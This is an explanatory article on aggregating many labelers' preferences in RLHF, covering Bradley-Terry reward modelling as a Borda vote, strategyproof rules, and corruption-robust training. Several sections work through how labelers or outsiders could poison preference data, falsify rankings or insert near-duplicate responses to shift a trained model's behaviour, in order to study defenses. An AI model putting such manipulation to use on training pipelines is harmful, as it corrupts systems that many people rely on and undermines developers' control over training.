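# Mechanism design for combining feedback from many different people in reinforcement learning, and its resistance to manipulation

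## Training on many people's judgments, and why someone might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its responses. A developer shows people pairs of responses, records which one each person prefers, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. These people, called labelers here, often want different things from the model, so the developer needs a procedure for combining their conflicting answers to train a single model. A labeler who understands the procedure may be able to shift the model towards their own preferences by answering dishonestly.

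Two older fields study problems of this kind. Social choice theory studies mathematically how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, with voting as the standard example. Mechanism design starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about, even though only they know what they prefer. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have applied both fields to RLHF.

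### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts with a language model that already writes fluent answers, gives it a prompt (a question or an instruction) and generates two responses. A labeler reads both and marks the better one. Some interfaces also let the labeler rate how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an eight-step scale from Anthropic's early work. In that work, as in other projects, the developer reduced each rating to a choice between the two responses before training on it.

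Next comes the reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score. Nobody can observe the true scores, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it sets the chance that a labeler prefers y at

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

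where r is the reward. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer then picks the reward function that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the response that the labeler chose and y⁻ the one that the labeler rejected. Only differences in score matter, since adding the same constant to both responses changes nothing.

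The last step trains the policy, the rule by which the finished system chooses its responses. A policy π assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give the classical objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model π_base. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift and grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old ones. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, developers include the penalty because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and without a penalty the policy drifts towards degenerate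 text that scores well.

If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)). Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, and 70 of 100 labelers prefer A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward that is higher than B's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. With β = 1, the trained system answers A 70% of the time. With β = 5, it answers A almost 99% of the time, even though 30 of the labelers preferred B.

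Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization. Rawat points out that this doesn't solve the problem of combining people's preferences, because the same score differences are implicit in the policy.

### How much current training relies on people

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this still depends on human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most providers depend heavily on RLHF and criticizes them for disclosing so little about it. Lambert is more cautious, writing that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model along with its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

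The shift from human to AI feedback is clearer than how much human feedback developers still use. In *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the same subject, Lambert recalls that developers of the first RLHF models could get reliable feedback only from people, until models of GPT-4's class arrived. AI feedback is also cheaper and faster. By his account, even a smallish contract for human comparisons can cost around half a million dollars and take six weeks to deliver.

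Developers have also added rewards that need no human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two of them alongside RLHF. One rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The other has an AI judge score each response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Preference data is still used, however. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. That phrase could cover comparisons by people, AI models or both.

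Human comparison is now one input among several. It probably matters most where no program can check the answer, such as on tone or contested political questions, which is also where people disagree. An AI judge doesn't remove this disagreement, because somebody still has to choose the principles it applies. Halpern and colleagues note that a written "constitution" of such principles is itself a product of combining people's views.

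### Disagreement and error

Two labels on the same pair of responses can conflict because a labeler was tired, misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Collecting more labels helps, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But labels can also conflict because two careful people want different things, such as a blunt answer and a gentle one, and more labels won't resolve that disagreement.

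The standard model treats each label as a noisy reading of one score that everybody shares, so it attributes all disagreement to error and makes labelers interchangeable. But the 70 to 30 split could come from two very different populations. In one, all hundred people lean slightly towards A and each would choose it seven times out of ten. In the other, seventy people always choose A and thirty always choose B. If each person answers once, the two populations produce the same labels on average and the same reward gap of 0.85. Yet a system that always answers A suits everyone fairly well in the first population and fails thirty people every time in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per labeler instead of one are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

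Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Economists measure this with utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a given person. In this section, social welfare means the sum of the labelers' utilities from a policy. Suppose each of the seventy gains 1 unit when the system answers A rather than B, while each of the thirty gains 5 units when it answers B rather than A. Always answering B then yields higher social welfare, by 150 to 70, although the labels favor A. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that two populations can generate identical comparison data even when the response with the higher welfare is different for each.

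A single reward model has to come down somewhere. For a given prompt it attaches one number to A and one to B, so that A leads, or B leads, or they tie, and a tie is a decision too. Fitting the model is therefore an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns many labelers' reports into one reward model or policy, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. (On pooled labels it ranks responses much as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would.)

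The thirty people in the example are tempted to misreport because they have no honest way to convey that they care five times as much. They may also have more influence than their number of labels suggests, because the developer uses the reward model to score prompts and responses that no labeler saw.

Real labelers may or may not act on the temptation to misreport. Rawat allows for labelers who are strategic, ideologically motivated, or merely inattentive. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and a contractor paid by the task may have little stake in how the finished system talks about politics. Misreporting seems more of a concern when a company collects preferences from its own users, as has happened in ChatGPT with two responses shown side by side, because those users will be affected by the result.

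### What social choice theory has to offer

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They ask which people should judge a model's outputs and by what criteria, how a developer should combine their judgments, and how the judgments people express relate to the preferences they hold. Strategic behavior makes the last question difficult.

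Their main proposal is to make the aggregation rule explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a voting rule merges the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, uses it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of everyone the system affects, and combines those ratings. The second version could correct for an unrepresentative pool of labelers, but only if the predictions are accurate for people who gave no feedback.

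The choice of rule matters a good deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules give different winners from the same honest ballots. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs elects B.

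Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, B wins with nine if everyone votes honestly. But the four voters in the fourth row like B least. If two of them name A instead of their real favorite, C, A wins by ten to nine.

### Strategyproof rules and the limits on them

A rule is strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the rule, tᵢ labeler i's true preferences, sᵢ any false report and t₋ᵢ any combination of reports by everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if

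uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ))

for every labeler and every choice of tᵢ, sᵢ and t₋ᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of a labeler whose true preferences are tᵢ. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, a course of action that is at least as good as any other no matter what the rest do. A labeler under such a rule has no reason to guess at other people's answers. A weaker version, approximate strategyproofness, lets a false report gain the labeler at most some small stated amount.

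Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved how demanding the full property is. Their theorem concerns social choice functions, which *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford online textbook, defines as rules that pick one winning alternative for each possible combination of individual rankings. Suppose that

- there are finitely many alternatives, and voters may hold any strict ranking of them;
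- the rule selects exactly one winner for every combination of rankings, without using chance;
- at least three alternatives can win, each under some combination of rankings.

Then the rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their top choice among the possible winners.

The theorem guarantees that every non-dictatorial rule of this kind has some situation in which a single voter gains by lying. It does not establish how often such situations arise or how large the gain is. Conitzer and colleagues mention that voters who know little about other people's preferences may find manipulation harder, but they would not depend on this, which they compare to relying on obscurity for computer security.

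The theorem's conclusion can fail if any of its conditions is relaxed. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof. So is drawing one participant at random and following that person's report, whatever the number of alternatives. Payments, such as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charge for the loss a participant's report imposes on others, change how much a participant gains by lying. RLHF also departs from the theorem's setting, since labelers usually report comparisons, not full rankings, and a policy assigns probabilities to responses. The theorem is best taken as a warning that an aggregation rule designed without considering incentives may be open to manipulation.

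### Three people on a line

The other solution is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose the outcomes lie on a line, as ratings from 0 to 10 do, and each person has one ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

Conitzer and colleagues use this setting to show what strategic feedback might look like. Three people rate a response. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the developer takes the mean, honest ratings produce a 5. The first person can lower the mean to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted, by reporting 0 instead. If the developer takes the median, the middle of the three ratings, the result is 6 whether the first person reports 3 or 0.

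To see why the median resists misreporting, suppose the ideal points are more spread out, at 3, 6 and 8. The median is 6, so the person at 6 already has the ideal result. The person at 3 wants a lower result, but any report below 6 leaves the median unchanged, and any report above 6 raises it. Likewise, the person at 8 wants a higher result but can only leave the median unchanged or lower it. Under the mean, every report affects the result, so both outer people gain by exaggerating. The mean of the true ideal points is about 5.7. The person at 3 can lower it to about 4.7 by reporting 0, and the person at 8 can raise it to about 6.3 by reporting 10.

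Hervé Moulin (1980) proved that the median belongs to a family of rules that are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Each rule combines n people's reported ideal points with n + 1 fixed points that the designer chose in advance, and selects the median of the combined list. Moulin also proved the converse, that any strategyproof rule that treats all people alike and uses only their ideal points has this form. With three people, placing two of the four fixed points at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Moving one fixed point from the top end to the bottom gives a rule that always selects the lowest report, so a designer can favor caution without rewarding exaggeration.

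Using the median to resist exaggeration can reduce total welfare. The median gives the smallest total loss if each person's loss is their distance from the outcome, but the mean does if the loss is the square of that distance. For honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the squared losses add up to 6 under the mean and 9 under the median.

The example also assumes, as Conitzer and colleagues state, that the rater's only aim is to move the combined rating towards their own. In RLHF, the rating of one response is used to help train a policy. A labeler who cares about the finished policy might accept a worse rating on this response if it taught the reward model something useful about thousands of others, and taking the median of three ratings does not prevent that.

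## Manipulating the data and manipulating the outcome

In the earlier example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first person could report a 0 without moving the median. The developer's records would then contain a false rating, but the outcome would be the same as with honest ratings.

Manipulating the data means making the recorded feedback differ from honest feedback, whether or not the trained policy changes. Manipulating the outcome means changing the trained policy in one's own favor. The false 0 manipulates only the data, but it could still do harm if the developer later reuses the same ratings and averages them, because it would pull the average down.

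### Honest labels and a changed outcome

The outcome can also change while every labeler answers honestly. Suppose 100 labelers compare three responses to a prompt. Fifty rank them A, B, C, thirty rank them B, C, A, and twenty rank them C, A, B. A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 50% of those with C, an average of 60%. B averages 55% and C 35%. With enough comparisons and a separate score for each response, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this average, so A gets the highest reward.

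Now add C′, a light paraphrase of C, and suppose that half the labelers prefer each version. B beats both versions 80% of the time, which raises its average to about 63%. A wins only 50% of its comparisons with each, so its average falls to about 57%. B now has the highest reward, although no labeler has lied or changed their preferences. A developer who trains hard on these scores will get a system that answers B.

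Near-duplicates like C′ are common because the candidate responses come from a language model, which tends to give the same few answers in many wordings, as Halpern and colleagues explain. These duplicates usually get into the data by accident, but someone who supplies or selects the candidates could add them on purpose to manipulate the outcome without falsifying any labels.

Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarize, worked out what a reward-learning method must do to resist this. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a response y′ very close to an existing response y is added, the two get nearly the same reward and the rewards of the responses already present barely change. Formally, for every tolerance δ > 0 there must be some distance such that, whenever y′ lies within that distance of y, neither difference exceeds δ.

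Ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails this test. The proposed fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If A, B and C started with equal weights, C and C′ would each get about half of C's old weight. Beating both would then help B no more than beating C did, and A would lead again.

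The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as responses change. It also assumes a map that places responses in a space and a way to measure distance there, so the developer still has to decide which answers count as close. A poor map might place two answers with opposite meanings close together because their wording differs only by a "not".

Halpern and colleagues also discuss maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can, however close they are, so handling exact copies isn't enough either.

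### What the labeler wants

Whether a false report succeeds depends on what the labeler wanted from it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set their work apart from research that relies on payments and from research in which labelers try to influence the estimated reward. The comparison points to three things a labeler might care about:

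- **Pay and effort.** A contractor who earns a fixed fee per comparison can click at random to finish sooner. This damages the data, but the contractor has no designs on the trained system. Payments for careful work address this problem.
- **The aggregate score or opinion.** A labeler may simply want a favorite response to score well, much as someone might rig votes to push a model up a public leaderboard.
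- **The final policy.** A labeler may want the finished system to behave in a certain way. Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is the more realistic assumption, because people care about what the system does, and the scores are only a step on the way.

A given change in score doesn't always change the policy by the same amount. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and is trained with β = 5, raising A's lead in score from 0.85 to 2 takes the probability of A from about 99% to almost 100%. A labeler who cares about the score gains a lot from this, but one who cares about the policy gains almost nothing. Moving A from 0.1 behind to 0.1 ahead, a much smaller change in score, takes its probability from 38% to 62%. A rule that gives labelers no reason to distort the scores may therefore still give them a reason to distort the policy.

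Kleine Buening and colleagues measure a labeler's gain by the final policy. In their model, each labeler answers a fixed set of comparisons and has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of a response, with weights θ* that describe what the labeler values. An honest labeler's answers are drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for θ*. A dishonest labeler answers in the same way but with other weights, θ̃. The rule is strategyproof if no choice of θ̃ raises the labeler's expected utility from the final policy, whatever data the others submit.

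This definition compares whole patterns of answering. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered letting labelers flip individual labels after giving them, but decided against it because it would blur the line between strategic manipulation and the correction of noise. Suppose a labeler's reward for A is 1 higher than for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this labeler chooses A in about 73 of 100 such comparisons and B in the other 27. If the labeler later changes a few of those 27 answers to A, it's hard to say whether that is a lie, because the change alters an honest answer but may also fix a slip. Under the definition they chose, a labeler who behaves as if A's lead were 2, and so picks A about 88 times, is misreporting, while one who picks A 75 times instead of 73 by chance is not.

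The definition covers only lies that some set of weights could have produced, so it may miss a labeler who lies on only one topic if the features don't single out that topic.

### Limiting the damage, whatever the motive

Another line of research looks for corruption-robust training methods, whose result stays close to the correct one even when a limited share of the data is wrong. The guarantee depends only on how much of the data is wrong, so it is the same whether the errors come from a tired labeler or a saboteur.

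Most of the literature implies the distinction between false data and a changed outcome but doesn't name it. Kleine Buening and colleagues come close to naming it when they contrast their "strategic" perspective with the "adversarial" one of corruption-robust training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learned voting rules and auctions, discusses strategic feedback and data poisoning under one heading and suggests the same defenses for both.

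*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and rewrite up to a share ε of the comparisons, including the responses as well as the labels. The defense fits a reward model, keeps the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that the model makes most probable, refits the model to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving noticeably. It also trains the policy against the least favorable reward function that still fits, to guard against the uncertainty that remains where the data are thin.

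The guarantee limits how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy. If the data cover every relevant feature of the responses, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it grows with √ε and with ε^(1/4). For 1% corruption, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and about 0.32. But each is multiplied by a term that grows with the length of the task and the number of features, so a developer can use the bounds to see how damage scales with corruption, but not to predict how large it will be. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and a July 2026 revision of their paper still leaves fine-tuning language models to future work.

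Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the comparisons but add a correction δᵢ to each one:

P(chosen response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)))

The method learns the rewards and the corrections together and adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each correction, where λ is between 0 and 1. A correction therefore stays at zero when the rewards already fit the label well. The method's formulas imply that once a comparison has a positive correction, its influence on the reward model stays at λ, however badly it fits. In ordinary training, the influence of a badly fitting label approaches 1.

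If s of the n labels are corrupt, their bound on the squared error of the learned rewards includes a term proportional to s/n. More data makes this term vanish only if s grows more slowly than n. A hundred corrupt labels matter less among ten thousand than among one thousand, but if 5% of every batch is corrupt, collecting more data does not shrink the term.

In experiments, the method also beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks and, with a version of the Llama 2 language model, on dialogue and summarization, with Claude 3 as the judge. For the robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues simulated labelers who were noisy, shortsighted or irrational, but none who were pursuing a goal. The theory allows for deliberate corruption, but the experiments don't test the method against someone who understands it and chooses which labels to falsify.

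Both papers assume that there is one true reward, which causes trouble when people disagree. Suppose that seventy labelers always prefer A and thirty always prefer B, all honestly. A developer who expects 10% corruption and trims the data as Mandal and colleagues propose will discard the ten labels that fit worst, all of them for B. The fit then rests on 70 labels against 20, and A's lead in fitted reward grows from 0.85 to 1.25. With β = 1, the system answers A 78% of the time instead of 70%, so the defense against false data moves the outcome further from what the honest minority wanted.

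### More recent work

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a single reward, but in a different setting, where several agents act in a shared environment, as self-driving cars do, and each has its own reward function. Each comparison has one label per agent, and an attacker can rewrite a fraction ε of the comparisons.

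The paper's guarantee bounds the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its behavior while the others kept theirs. For n agents, the bound grows almost in proportion to nε if the data cover everything, and with n√ε under a weaker condition, plus terms that shrink as the dataset and the computation grow. The methods for reaching these bounds take too long to run in general, so the paper also offers a faster algorithm for a looser kind of equilibrium.

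Nika and colleagues assume that the original labels are honest. Their equilibrium describes how the agents act after training, so it does not imply that labelers have a reason to be honest. They also train one policy per agent, so they don't have to combine conflicting preferences into a single system.

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) criticizes robust methods that rely on agreement among evaluators, because they treat honest evaluators as outliers when most evaluators share a bias. It proposes occasionally checking evaluators against something the developer can verify, such as a fact or a safety rule. Each check multiplies an evaluator's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the evaluator's error on the check and η sets how fast the weight changes.

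If every biased evaluator has a larger expected error than every honest one, by a margin of at least γ, the biased group's combined weight after t checks is at most

(number biased / number honest) · exp(−ηγt)

With four biased evaluators for every honest one and ηγ = 0.1, this limit falls from 4 to about 0.03 after fifty checks.

An evaluator who wants to keep their influence has to stay roughly honest. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an evaluator loses their influence if their bias exceeds 2σ, where σ is the noise in the checks, but one with a smaller bias can keep it. The proof also assumes that the checks measure the true reward without bias, although the paper introduces them as simple constraints that capture only part of it. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic but much harder to defend for tone or politics, where there may be no correct answer to check against.

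### Passing one test and failing the other

Strategyproofness and corruption-robustness don't imply each other. Suppose 101 people rate a response from 0 to 10, and each prefers a result closer to their ideal. Fifty-one want a 10 and fifty want a 0. They all rate honestly, and then an outsider alters one rating.

| Rule | Can a rater ever gain by misreporting? | Honest result | Result after the worst single alteration |
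|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one fixed rater, who wants a 10 | No | 10 | 0 |
| Median | No | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | Yes | 5.05 | 4.95 |

Following one fixed rater is a dictatorship. Nobody else's report has any effect, and the dictator gets the result they want by asking for it, so no one has a reason to lie. But an outsider who alters the dictator's rating controls the result completely while touching less than 1% of the data. The same goes for RLHF if the developer trains on one labeler's preferences and ignores the other hundred. (With only a few noisy labels, even a dictator could gain a little by exaggerating, because more decisive answers would drown out the noise.)

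The median fails here because opinion is split almost evenly. To move it, the outsider has to change the rating of someone who wanted a 10, and that person would never have made the change themselves. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this because it only rules out lies that benefit the person whose rating is misreported, and this lie hurts them.

The mean moves by only a tenth of a point, and altering a share ε of the ratings moves it by at most 10ε. But raters whose ideals lie between the extremes can still gain by exaggerating.

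Corruption-robust methods require that only a small share of the reports be false. If all the labelers slant their answers a little in their own favor, every report may be false, and a guarantee that holds for up to 5% corruption no longer applies. A strategyproof rule removes each labeler's reason to slant their answers. It doesn't protect against a labeler who will accept a worse result to do damage, or against an outsider who tampers with the records. The standard definition of strategyproofness also covers only one labeler lying at a time, so a group that coordinates its lies may still gain.

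## Pooled labels: ordinary reward modelling as a Borda vote

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley-Terry reward model is, in effect, holding an election under the Borda count. With four alternatives, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last, and the highest total wins. Suppose five labelers hold these preferences over four responses to a prompt:

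| Labelers | Ranking | Points for A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B, C, D, A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 11 | 12 | 6 | 1 |

B wins by 12 to 11, although three of the five labelers rank A first. Opinions differ on whether this is a fault. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar result counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, though they also mention the classic complaint that it can favor bland answers over distinctive ones. Here every labeler ranks B first or second, while one ranks A last.

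The totals come out the same if labelers compare pairs instead of submitting rankings. A response earns one point from a labeler for every response it beats in that labeler's ranking. A's 11 points are three wins against B, four against C and four against D. Divided by the 15 comparisons in which each response takes part, the totals become win rates of 73% for A and 80% for B. (This is the average that the near-duplicate shifted in the earlier example.)

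### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda score

Fix a prompt. Let q(z) be the chance that the developer draws response z for a comparison, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of labelers who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its expected win rate against a randomly drawn opponent:

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y ≻ z)

A comparison of y with itself counts as a tie, worth one half. Write σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training chooses the rewards r that minimize

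−Σ_y Σ_z q(y) · q(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

If the developer raises r(y) slightly and leaves the other rewards alone, this loss changes at the rate

q(y) · Σ_z q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum the rate must be zero for every response, which gives

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate the model predicts for it. The best fit makes the two equal for each response, even if it gets some individual pairs wrong.

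The second step uses the function f(t) = Σ_z q(z) · σ(t − r(z)), with the fitted rewards r held fixed. This function is strictly increasing, and Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every response y, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the example, with every pair equally common, the fit puts B's reward about 0.30 above A's. The model therefore predicts that labelers will choose B over A 57% of the time, when 60% actually choose A. This error arises because B does so well against C and D.

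Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for RLHF and explained what it implies when labelers disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, with enough data, direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda order in how much it multiplies each response's probability. The Borda winner gets the largest multiplier, but it may still be a rare answer if the starting model hardly ever gave it.

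### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the developer knows the labelers' preferences on every pair and can score each response independently of the others, with no limit on the scores. It also assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, that response's fitted reward grows without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards.

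Real datasets contain only a sample of the comparisons. A bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) implies that, in large samples, the error in the estimated Borda scores shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelers, so halving it takes about four times as many people. Asking the same people for more comparisons helps only up to a point, because it doesn't show what everyone else wants.

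The winner also depends on which pairs labelers compare. *Aggregation* warns that developers may oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and may send different pairs to different groups of labelers. Suppose the developer in the example draws A and B four times as often as C and D. A's Borda score is then 0.60 and B's is 0.56, so A wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

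### How one false ranking changes the winner

When pairs are again equally common, one of the first three labelers can make their favorite response, A, win by falsely ranking their second choice, B, last. If they report A, C, D, B instead of A, B, C, D, then B loses two points, C and D gain one each, and A wins by 11 to 10.

The labeler has to lie about only two of the six pairs, marking C and D as better than B, and can answer every comparison involving A honestly. This turns B's lead of 0.30 in the Bradley-Terry fit into a lead of about 0.25 for A. If the starting model gives the four responses equal probability and the developer trains with β = 5, the chance that the system answers A rises from 18% to 77%, while C stays below 1%.

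Whether the new outcome is worse depends on the standard, since it matches the majority's first choice. B's supporters can use the same tactic. If the labeler who ranks B, A, C, D reports B, C, D, A, then B leads A again, 10 to 9. If all three of A's supporters then put B last, C wins with 10 points to A's 9 and B's 6, even though all five labelers honestly prefer B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive but don't test it. They argue that reward modelling amounts to a Borda count and, citing a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett, that voters under Borda may gain by misreporting. This establishes that the incentive exists, but not how often real labelers could exploit it or whether any do. When a prompt has only two responses and the score of each is unconstrained, Borda reduces to a majority vote and the incentive disappears.

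### Keeping only the majority's label

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several labels on each pair, train only on the majority's choice, and treat the minority labels as noise. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score counts how many majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by that count is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

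In the example, A beats B by three labelers to two and beats both C and D by four to one. A therefore wins three contests, B two, C one and D none. Neither of B's supporters can prevent A's victory by misreporting on their own, because A would still have a majority in every contest.

The Copeland rule is still not strategyproof in general, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it once the developer adds a rule for breaking ties. The opportunities to gain by lying are distributed differently than under Borda. Each reversed label moves a response's total by one point under Borda, whereas most reversed labels change nothing under Copeland, but one in a close contest can transfer a whole win. Copeland also treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a unanimous vote, so the developer loses information about how much people disagree.

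*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. When a pair has only one label, that label is trivially the majority of the labels collected, though most people might have answered differently.

Pooling also limits which voting rules a developer can switch to later. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in a ranking, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be computed from the share of labelers who prefer each response in each pair. The Copeland rule, which doesn't award points by position, can also be computed from those shares. Plurality voting requires the number of people who rank each response first, which the pooled comparisons don't contain.

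### When responses share parameters

An actual reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so it can judge responses that nobody labeled, but it can't set each response's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and only the weights are learned. They proved that Bradley-Terry training can then violate unanimity, the requirement that if every labeler prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. The Borda theorem rules this out when each score can be set independently.

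Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Here is a version with specific numbers:

| Response | a | a′ | b | b′ | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Second feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Sixty percent of labelers put weights of 1 and 4 on the two features and rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other 40% use weights of −1 and 0 and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the larger group because c′ has a higher value on the second feature and the smaller group because it has a lower value on the first.

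Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all these preferences gives weights of about 0.22 and 0.09. With these weights, c gets a reward of 0 and c′ about −0.02, so the model wrongly ranks c above c′. Most of the comparisons are between responses that differ a lot, and these comparisons determine the weights. The resulting compromise puts a positive weight on the first feature and too little on the second, so the rewards reflect neither group's reason for preferring c′.

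The same failure occurs with other common loss functions. Training on majority labels doesn't fix it either. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule of this kind can guarantee unanimity if it uses only those labels. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as their weights, but according to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure also occurs in richer classes of reward model.

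Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies unanimity, meaning it never reverses a preference that everyone shares. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put there. If a majority ranks one response first, the rule does too. They did not try to show that it trains better models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports experiments with another linear method, which violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley-Terry training on both synthetic and real data. Unanimity does not remove the incentive to lie, because it only constrains how a rule treats reported preferences.

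### Hidden context and distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between labelers as one case of a wider problem they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeler is, what instructions they had or how tired they were. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although poorer students badly need the information.

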